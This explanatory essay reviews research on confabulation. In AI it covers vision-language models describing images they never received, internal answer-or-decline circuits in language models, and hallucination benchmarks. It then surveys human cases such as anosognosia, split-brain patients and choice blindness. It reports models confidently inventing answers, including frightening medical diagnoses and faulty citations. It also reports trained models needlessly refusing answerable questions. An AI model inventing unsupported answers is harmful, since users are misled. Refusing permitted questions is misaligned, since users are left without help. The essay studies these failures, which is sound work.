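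Other ways of directing models to the evidence had similar results. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures had been altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, supplied enlarged views of the relevant area, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for several open models or made them worse. That study's prompts made the test deliberately hard by mentioning the usual fact before asking the question.

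Training on the specific task helps more, but the benefit is narrow. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small models that had scored 0% on altered animals reached 22–35% after training on computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. They improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects.

### Answers without an image

If expectations can override an image, they may also be enough to produce an answer when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and gave them to models without any pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that benchmarks often add,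 most did so 90–100% of the time.

When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images it hadn't received, it reported diseases more often than normal results. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. If an upload fails without warning, a user could get a frightening diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

These tests can't show whether seeing an image prevents confabulation, because the model had none to look at. They do show that a detailed description is poor evidence that a model has used an image. A high score is also poor evidence, since four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images or videos. Luck explains part of that, because a model that gets 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing among four options. But luck can't explain why a small text-only model,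 trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from it. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with plain black ones and asked nine open models 1,000 questions each. In every model, a probe could distinguish black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. Pixtral-12B still made up an answer in 72% of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models declined 93–98% of the time. In two older model families, larger models made up answers more often than smaller ones. Since the black image registered in all nine models, the differences in how often they made up answers must come from what happens afterwards.

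Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A vision-language model learns by minimising the same cross-entropy loss as a text model. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H stand for the average uncertainty about the answer. The most that a model can gain by using the image is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

An image can reduce a model's training loss by at most the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question, minus what remains after also seeing the image. Suppose training includes many questions about the colour of bananas, and the answer is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise. The uncertainty before seeing the image is only about 0.29 bits, so the image can't reduce the loss by more than that. If the two colours were equally common, it could reduce the loss by one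 bit. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when answers are predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn from the loss what to write in those cases.

Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with the right image, a black image and two wrong images, and trained the model to decline unless the image was the right one. Across ten base models, the rate of answers unsupported by the image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Invented answers about black images disappeared, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image similar to the right one, such as another patient's X-ray. Training on general examples of refusal did not have this effect.

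The improvement came with a drawback, as four trained versions of one model wrongly declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right image. The models improved without gaining a new sense or any experience of the world. Much of this kind of confabulation came from what training had rewarded, and changing the training examples removed it.

### Seeing from the start

Nearly all these systems learned language first and received images later. Harnad wanted the meanings of words to be built up from the ability to recognise things, and LeCun wants systems to learn how the world behaves before they learn to talk about it. Both could fairly reply that adding images to a trained language model is not what they meant. The experiments refute the simple claim that sensory input stops confabulation, but they don't show whether a system that learned from perception and action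 from the beginning would confabulate.

The human results give the sensory argument some support. People also know that rabbits have two ears, yet almost all count four when the picture shows four. They learned about rabbits partly by looking, and perhaps that taught them to trust what they clearly see over what they expect. But people differ from these models in many other ways, and people with healthy eyes also confabulate.

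Existing video and robotic systems don't settle the question. Asadi and colleagues withheld the input on two video benchmarks, among others, but the models they tested were again built mainly on language. Many robots that follow spoken instructions also run on such models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, for example, is a version of Gemini. A better candidate is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from more than a million hours of video and could then plan the movements of a robot arm after training on 62 hours of robot recordings. But it predicts how a scene will develop and does not make statements, so it cannot confabulate in the sense of giving a false account. Its developers connected it to a language model so that it could answer questions, and this brought in expectations learned from text.

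There has been only limited testing of whether models make fewer errors when they can re-examine an image. Vo and colleagues let o4-mini crop and enlarge pictures, and its accuracy on altered images rose from 23% to 25%. The model used these tools on only 30% of the questions. It was right more often when it spent longer using them, which suggests that the ability to look again helps little if a model rarely uses it.

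Learning from sight might not remove the expectations themselves, either. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the models gave the usual number almost as often as before, so recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to prompt that answer. We can't tell from this whether the models had learned the number from text or from images, but a system trained on video would see thousands of parrots with two legs and hardly any with three, and would form the same expectation. Whether it then confabulated would depend on how much weight it gave to the picture, and on whether doing so had ever mattered in its training.

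## How a model comes to answer instead of saying it does not know

Hong and Quan's probes could tell from a model's internal numbers that an image was black, yet some of the models described it anyway. Text-only models do something similar. Before a model writes its first word, it is often possible to tell from its internal numbers that the question has no answer or that necessary facts are missing, but the model still answers. In these cases the model lacks information and also makes poor use of its internal signal of the problem.

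### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a warning in Google's Gemma models. They separated the models' internal activity into many patterns, called features. Some features became active when a question named a sports player, film, city or song that the model knew about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. The researchers could make a model decline questions about famous names by strengthening the features for unfamiliar ones, and could make it invent facts about names it did not know by strengthening the features for familiar ones.

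*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model said Michael Jordan played basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the features for declining, although the model didn't know his papers.

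This explains errors about half-familiar names, but many unanswerable questions contain no unfamiliar name. For example, a passage may leave out the fact the user wants.

### The choice before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and declining. They examined the moment just before the model writes its first token. At that point it has a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal to answer, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then calculated a margin:

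margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of a declining token

The margin is positive when the best answering token is more probable than the best declining token, and negative when it is less probable. For one unanswerable question the margin was 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26).

The sign of the first-token margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time. Most exceptions were replies that started as an answer and then changed course.

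The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that is on topic but does not contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require facts from several documents, one of which is missing.

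The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one of the Qwen models to 41% for one of the Gemma models.

How often the models answered also depended on why the question was unanswerable. On average, the ten models answered 39% of questions whose passage lacked the answer, 33% of questions about things nobody knows and only 10% of MuSiQue questions with a document removed. The 10% reflects some ability to notice the gap, which seems encouraging for systems that retrieve documents, since an incomplete search leaves the same kind of gap. It also reflects general caution with these questions, because the models declined about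 42% of them even when they had every document.

### Early pushes to answer, late pushes to decline

The margin can be divided among the parts of the model. Each layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward part, and each of these components adds its output to a running total. The model computes its final scores from that total. If we hold one rescaling step fixed, the margin is therefore a sum,

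margin = c + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

where each v is the contribution of one component and c collects a few leftover terms. A positive contribution pushes towards answering and a negative one towards declining.

Nguyen and colleagues tracked the sum across the model's layers on unanswerable questions. For about the first 80% of the layers, the sum moved towards answering, whether the model eventually answered or declined. It then fell sharply below zero when the model correctly declined. When the model wrongly answered, the sum kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse the decision.

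To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each candidate a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They first tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every dial towards 0 and, in a separate run, towards 1. A dial moves with the push unless its component makes a difference. The researchers labelled components as promoting answers if they stayed on despite the push towards 0, and as promoting abstention if they stayed off despite the push towards 1.

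The researchers call the two groups together the commit-abstain circuit. In the median model it contains 5.2% of all components, yet their contributions alone give the right sign for the margin in 88% of cases. The components labelled as promoting answers tend to be in earlier layers.

Multiplying the output of the abstention group by up to three reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the other group had the opposite effects.

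Removing the components labelled as promoting answers should have made the models decline more often. Instead, 31.7% of all inputs switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The labelling method may explain this. A component gets the "answer" label if it pushes towards answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that does nothing on answerable questions and pushes hard towards declining on unanswerable ones would also qualify. Some components labelled as promoting answers may therefore help a model decline.

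Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this group maintains the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. That conclusion fits the result, but it makes the group's label misleading. The layer-by-layer sums don't depend on the labels, so they are better evidence that the push to decline to answer comes late and is often too weak.

Some answers that counted as wrong were not made up. One passage reported that many of the Labour Party's key figures had failed to return to the Scottish Parliament. The question asked whose key figures had returned, and a small Ministral model replied that Labour's had not. The circuit's contributions came to −5.22, strongly favouring a refusal, but the rest of the model raised the margin to +1.37. The reply counted as an error because the model did not decline, but it corrects the mistake in the question and roughly agrees with the passage. The 27%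 therefore probably includes some replies that most readers would accept.

### What a second check can recover

If the warning is present but too weak to stop the model from answering, another program might be able to detect and use it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. The same kind of classifier trained on random components outside the circuit did about as well as the margins, so the useful information was concentrated in the circuit.

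Accuracy differs greatly between the three sets of questions, which the overall figure does not show. The table gives error rates on the test questions, calculated from the researchers' reported accuracy and recall.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Unanswerable, but model answered | With classifier | Answerable, but model declined | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
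| The passage lacks the answer | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| A document is missing | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

The classifier worked very well on questions that nobody can answer. These may be easier to recognise, since it is often obvious that a question is about the future. With passages and documents, most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals. When a document was missing, the classifier more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer. A stricter cut-off would prevent some of those answers but cause more refusals. As it stands, the method makes these models more useful with documents but hardly less likely to confabulate.

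Another approach is to let the model write an answer and show it only if it is likely to be correct. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. After the model answered, they asked it whether the answer was correct and compared the scores of the tokens "True" and "False". They converted the difference into a probability that the answer was correct, using 500 questions with known answers. The system showed the answer only if that probability was above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

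The system answered 20.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to do the checking, using 8,000 of the original model's answers marked as right or wrong. With this checker, the system answered 30.9% of the questions and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, so the improvement did not come from declining more often.

The improvement did not carry over well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. The trained checker still did better than the untrained one, but it scored worse than a program that always declines, because its answers were not accurate enough to make up for the penalties on wrong ones. Terven and colleagues also tried training the answering model with rewards that penalised mistakes, and found no consistent benefit. That training used only 504 questions, so training on more might succeed.

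### Errors that survive every rephrasing

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the fact. Similarly, many people who know that the ark was Noah's answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. Kim and colleagues call the corresponding error in models a semantic illusion. They propose testing for it by asking the same question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and five settings for how the program picks tokens, without ever adding a hint.

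If the model was wrong at first but right under at least one of these conditions, the error is a semantic illusion. If it was never right but expressed doubt at least once, the error counts as expressed uncertainty. If it was wrong every time and never expressed doubt, Kim and colleagues call the error a confabulation. "Persistent error" is a clearer name, since a semantic illusion can also be a made-up answer.

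The researchers applied the test to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered trivia questions and SimpleQA questions from memory. They used three instructions that asked for only the answer, such as "Return a concise answer only." They then added a fourth, telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how the wrong answers were divided, based on about ten wordings of each question.

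| Instructions | Persistent errors | Right at least once | Never right, some doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for the answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that permits "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Telling the models they could decline to answer nearly eliminated the persistent errors, most of which became expressions of uncertainty. The models could evidently express doubt about most of these questions, but did so only when told they could. This agrees with the evidence from models' internals that a warning is often present before they answer.

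However, a question left the first column if the model said "I don't know" under any one condition, even if it gave confident wrong answers under all the others, so the 4% is not the share of replies that were confidently wrong. The fall from 36% to 4% shows how many questions could get the models to express doubt at least once, not how reliably they would express it to a user.

The middle column also relies on a lenient test of what a model knows. Across all 30 wordings, Llama answered the typical semantic illusion correctly only 13% of the time, and Gemma 17%. Some of these correct answers could be luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each try would have a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent tries (1 − 0.95³⁰). The wordings are not independent, so the real effect of luck is smaller, but one correct answer is still weak evidence that a model knows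 a fact.

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, even though they should be ideal for such errors. The other methods corrected very few. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the particular fact the model lacks. Retrieval has the same weakness when it returns passages on the right topic without the answer.

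This does not show that permission to decline works better than added knowledge, because added knowledge is meant to produce the right answer, which is harder than replacing a wrong answer with none. But a user who cannot get the right answer is usually better off with no answer than with a false one, and permission takes only one sentence to give.

Many of the detection methods were least useful for confident errors, where users most need them. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty, and these gave their highest hallucination scores to questions on which the model had already expressed doubt. They missed half of the persistent errors, which remained after the model was allowed to say "I don't know". Methods based on the model's internal numbers did better on persistent errors than methods based on doubt in the text, as expected, since the text of a confident error expresses no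 doubt. The tests used only two small models, so they are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a leading one.

### Instructions that leave no room for doubt

The answer-only instructions in Kim and colleagues' experiment put pressure on the models by demanding brevity and by mentioning no alternative to answering. One asked for "only the entity/date/name", which excludes "I don't know". The experiment can't separate the effects of these two pressures, but the results with the fourth instruction suggest that the lack of an alternative mattered a great deal.

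Asking for a confidence score did not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues asked for a best guess and a score from 0% to 100%, models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers. The scores were close to zero only when the model had already declined to answer or said it did not know, so they added little to what the model had already said.

Small changes in wording also had large effects in Moon's tests of abstention and in Asadi and colleagues' tests with missing images. Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing during training, and a prompt that doesn't allow for doubt encourages it during use. People also make more things up when an interviewer will not accept "I don't know".

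Asking for citations can have a similar effect if the model can't look anything up. HalluHard required citations, and models without web search had to supply them from memory, often with faulty references. Fan and colleagues did not run the same questions without this requirement, so we can't tell how many of these references it caused. But a faulty reference makes a claim look sourced, and leaving the reference out would avoid that.

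Giving a model permission to decline is also imprecise. Moon's results showed that it can make a model decline more often without making it much better at choosing when to do so.

### Wrong answers and refusals in the newest models

The models in these experiments are mostly small, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers or must run it thousands of times. For the leading models, the best current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), contains factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always declines scores zero.

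The benchmark also has a measure called the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not get right. It shows how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, and is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, in the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1 (2026), with 79% of its answers correct. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it didn't know the answer, it therefore gave a wrong one about 57% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. Rounding means that the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but it would still be more than half.

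Even so, progress has been fast. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The current version is also harder for most models because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the current version, at 4% each, so leading companies can build models that rarely give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. A low rate does not prove that a model knows much, because a program that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Another very small model has the lowest rate on the older leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%.

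The rate can also rise sharply while the number of wrong answers hardly changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two earlier Claude models on the older version of the test. The second and third columns of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
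| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |

Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and about half of the additional answers were right. Although the hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points, wrong answers rose by less than two points as a share of all questions. Correct answers rose by the same amount, so the net score did not change.

This is a change from the benchmark's first results, when Anthropic's models led and Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed their lead to low hallucination rates. Claude Opus 5 followed the newer pattern. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, it answers more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Its net score still improved by seven points.

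The net score permits a good deal of guessing, because with a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model benefits from answering whenever its confidence is above 50%. It could raise its score even if four in ten of those answers were wrong. That may suit someone who can easily check the answer. For a drug dose or a legal citation, a much higher confidence threshold would make sense, and a model with a lower net score could be the safer choice.

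## People who confabulate with the evidence in front of them

Contact with the world does not always prevent confabulation. People can look at something twice, check a record or ask somebody else, but some patients with brain damage still make things up about what is in front of them. Healthy people can do it too, although researchers disagree about how often.

### Patients who deny blindness or paralysis

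A stroke that destroys the visual areas at the back of the brain can leave a person blind even though their eyes still work. A few of these patients insist they can see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes a woman of 83 who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and made up descriptions of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man of 61 who could recognise objects only by touch. He said he could see, and wrongly described the objects his doctors showed him.

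These patients could not see that they were wrong, but they had other evidence. The woman presumably felt it when she walked into things. According to *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, nobody knows why such patients deny their blindness. One theory is that the stroke also damages connections within the brain, so that the areas responsible for speech and awareness get no signal that sight has failed.

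Many patients who deny that they are paralysed have the evidence in front of them, because they can see the limb. Doctors call this denial anosognosia, and they can demonstrate the paralysis by asking the patient to clap. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, patients with severe cases don't acknowledge the problem even then, and some say they have made movements that never happened. Other patients fail to notice things on their left. *Visuospatial Neglect* reports that when a doctor asks how they missed every target on the left of a page, some reply that they were tired or that the task was boring.

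The main dispute is whether these patients do not know about their disability or cannot bear to know. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, traces both ideas to Joseph Babinski, the neurologist who coined the term "anosognosia" in 1914. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how Weinstein and Kahn later asked relatives what the patients had been like before their strokes. Patients who denied their paralysis had more often coped with earlier troubles by denying them. However, relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysed arm may remember earlier denials more readily.

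Motive alone also doesn't explain why the condition usually follows damage to the right half of the brain, since a paralysed right arm is at least as distressing as a paralysed left one. Lost sensation is a simpler explanation and may account for why a patient doesn't feel that an arm is weak, but it doesn't explain why seeing the arm lie still makes no difference. Overlooking one side of space doesn't explain every case either, because *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that only about half of these patients have that problem. Several causes may be involved, and in each case the evidence is available to the patient but does not change what the patient says.

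### Explaining an action without knowing its cause

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After the operation, each half sees only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and each controls the opposite hand. The left half usually controls speech. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues gave the two halves different information and then asked the patient to explain what he had done.

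*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, matching the claw, and to a shovel with his left, matching the snow. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

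The half of his brain that produced this answer had information about the claw, the two cards and the movements of both hands, and the answer fits all of it. That half lacked only information about the snow scene, which was the real reason he picked the shovel. He could have said that he didn't know why he had picked it, but nothing in his reply suggested that anything was missing.

*A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which the researchers flashed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood, and when they asked him why, he said he needed to stretch. He routinely answered such questions calmly, with a story that made sense of what he had just done.

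Researchers still dispute whether these patients were explaining their own actions. The review *Split-Brain* traces the idea of a divided consciousness to early tests in which patients seemed unaware of an object shown on their left, yet could pick it out with the left hand. If the right hemisphere has a mind of its own, the speaking hemisphere was explaining an action it had not chosen; if it does not, one person was misreporting his own reasons. "A little history goes a long way" treats it as unresolved whether all split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. The answer would change how we describe the patient, but the explanation about the chicken shed was made up either way.

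It is harder to say what these cases reveal about healthy people. Employers may favour an attractive candidate and sincerely explain the choice by the candidate's qualifications, which looks like confabulation too. *Reason and less* warns that the differences may be greater than the similarities. Surgery had cut off the speaking half of the patient's brain from the cause of his action, whereas an employer's brain is intact. Testing whether healthy people confabulate requires a situation in which the experimenter knows that the reason they give can't be the real one.

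### Reasons for a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to switch photographs that people had chosen. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs. In three of them, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face, so the participant was holding the wrong photograph when asked to explain the choice.

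Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, so the researchers excluded them. The others noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Even those with unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. Including swaps that participants identified in interviews afterwards, the overall total was at most 26%. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

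Some of the explanations can't have been true. For instance, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might hold the other woman's photograph and say that he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations matched the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the photograph they were holding. Many, such as "she has a nice face", were too general to classify because they could apply to either woman.

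Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and certain as the rest. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people often make up their reasons for ordinary choices too. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because true and invented explanations can sound equally confident, and the researchers had no way to check the reasons people gave when they held the photograph they had chosen.

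The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Those who expected to take their favourite home were no better at noticing, the British Psychological Society reported, so lack of interest in the outcome probably doesn't explain the result.

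### Whether the participants were only being polite

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap and kept quiet about it. The interviewers first asked open questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They then described an experiment with secret swaps and asked participants whether they would notice. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% were sure that they would notice such a swap. Finally, the interviewers revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Many participants were surprised, and some did not believe it at first.

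The interviews are good evidence, but participants reported about half of all the detections only afterwards. Only one of those reports came in answer to the open question about anything odd, and the rest came after more pointed questions. The participants who reported a swap only then had either noticed it and said nothing, or worked out what must have happened once they had heard about swaps.

Two later studies from the same group bear on the politeness objection. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement, so participants in these experiments are willing to object. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues examined whether a swap affects later choices. If it does, politeness is a poor explanation, because someone who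 was only playing along would have no reason to start preferring the other face.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for the objection. The researchers ran the experiment on a computer with eight swaps per person, first with colour photographs of varied subjects and then with black-and-white faces. Participants reported a little over half of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick, showed participants all the pairs again and asked them which ones had been swapped. Participants picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported with the colour photographs, but only 20 of 68 with the faces.

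When the researchers asked whether anything about the colour-photograph experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures before they were told about the trick. Ten participants had never objected during the experiment. Nine of these said they had thought the swaps were part of the task, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew the choice was not theirs, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

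Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything. In the experiment with faces, they widened even when the participant neither reported the swap nor picked it out later. These people may have noticed the swap and then forgotten it, or the brain may register a mismatch that never reaches awareness. Grassi and colleagues favour the first explanation, but pupil size can't show which is right.

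Their results largely rule out choice blindness for colour photographs on a computer. The evidence is weaker for faces. Participants failed to pick out most of the unreported swaps, and more than a third of the pairs they did pick were wrong. However, unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so failing to pick one out later doesn't prove that the person missed the swap. Grassi and colleagues see no reason why silent detection should occur only on computers, but they did not test the card trick, in which participants can't blame a computer error or a mistaken key press.

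*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, suggests that trust in the experimenter plays a part. The team staged a computer crash after the first of three swaps and had an actor, posing as a researcher, repair it either competently or clumsily. On every trial, participants could press a button marked "I chose the other card". On the next swap, 44% of those who had watched the clumsy repair pressed it, compared with 11% after the competent repair and 13% when there was no crash. By the last swap, the clumsy-repair group pressed it at about the same rate as the group that had seen no crash.

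The experiment does not show whether distrust made people look harder or speak up more. Marchant and colleagues note that tests of how much a person wants to please others have consistently failed to predict who detects swaps. That counts against a polite personality as the reason some people miss them, but a person need not be especially polite to assume that an experimenter has handed over the right card.

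Many studies have found that participants seldom report noticing the swap. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. But the result does not hold in all conditions. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people noticed nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct. The 13% figure therefore probably overstates how easily people lose track of their choices. Some participants seem to miss the swap and sincerely explain a choice they never made, mostly when the options are unfamiliar and the choice matters little.

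### A genuine photograph and a false memory

The photographs in these experiments contradicted what participants had chosen, but a genuine photograph that contradicts nothing can also mislead people. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004) studied this in *True Photographs and False Memories* because some psychotherapists had advised clients to look through family albums for cues to forgotten childhood abuse.

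The researchers asked 45 students to remember three events from primary school. Parents had supplied two true stories. In the third, which was false, the student and a friend put Slime, a brightly coloured toy gel, in their teacher's desk in first or second grade. All the parents reported that this had never happened. The false story used the real teacher's name and read as if a parent had written it. Twenty-three of the students, chosen at random, also received their class photograph from each year. The interviewer encouraged everyone to picture the scene, asked them to try to remember the Slime event every day for a week, and then interviewed them again.

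Two judges read the transcripts without knowing which students had photographs. They counted a false memory only if the student seemed to believe that he or she was remembering the prank. By the second interview, 65.2% of the students with a photograph met that standard, compared with 22.7% of those without one. However, the paper's significance test and its total of 21 false memories fit six students without a photograph (27.3%), not five. With either figure, the photograph more than doubled the rate.

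Students with false memories rated them about as vivid and certain as their memories of the true events. After learning that one of the three stories was false, all but three students correctly named the Slime prank. Most of the experiment had concerned that event, which made it easy to guess, so their answers are weak evidence that they had doubted it all along. Several were astonished to learn they had guessed right, and one said, "No way! I remember it!"

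The photograph was accurate, but it wasn't evidence of the prank, because the same picture would exist whether or not anyone had touched the teacher's desk. It didn't noticeably improve the students' ratings of their memories of the true events. Students with photographs reported working on the memory about as often as students without them (6.0 times versus 5.7), so extra effort probably doesn't explain the difference.

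### How people judge where a memory came from

Lindsay and colleagues explain part of the effect by source monitoring, the process by which people judge whether they saw something, heard about it or imagined it. According to this theory, a memory has no label recording its origin, so people infer the origin from qualities such as the memory's visual detail, its familiarity and its fit with what else they know. These clues are usually good because real events tend to leave more detail than imagined ones, but they mislead people when an imagined event is unusually detailed or familiar.

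Suppose a student tries to picture the prank without a photograph. She may not remember what her teacher looked like or who was in her class, so the scene stays vague and feels imagined. With the photograph, she can give the teacher the right face and choose a likely accomplice from the second row. A week later, she remembers the teacher's face and the accomplice's grin together with the Slime. The teacher's face is accurate, but she has forgotten that it came from the photograph. The scene now has the detail of a real memory, so she takes it for one.

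Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the photograph may also have encouraged false memories by making the parent's story seem more authoritative and by giving students something to speculate about. In an earlier study they cite, people who speculated freely about a false event in the first interview were more likely to report a memory of it later. The experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

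### Doctored photographs and later tests

Four of the five researchers had already tried a doctored photograph in a study published in 2002. For each of 20 students, they checked with a relative that the student had never been in a hot-air balloon, then edited a childhood picture to show the student in one. They showed each student the fake with three genuine childhood photographs and held three interviews over one to two weeks. Lindsay and colleagues report that 20% of the students developed complete false memories of the ride and 30% developed partial ones.

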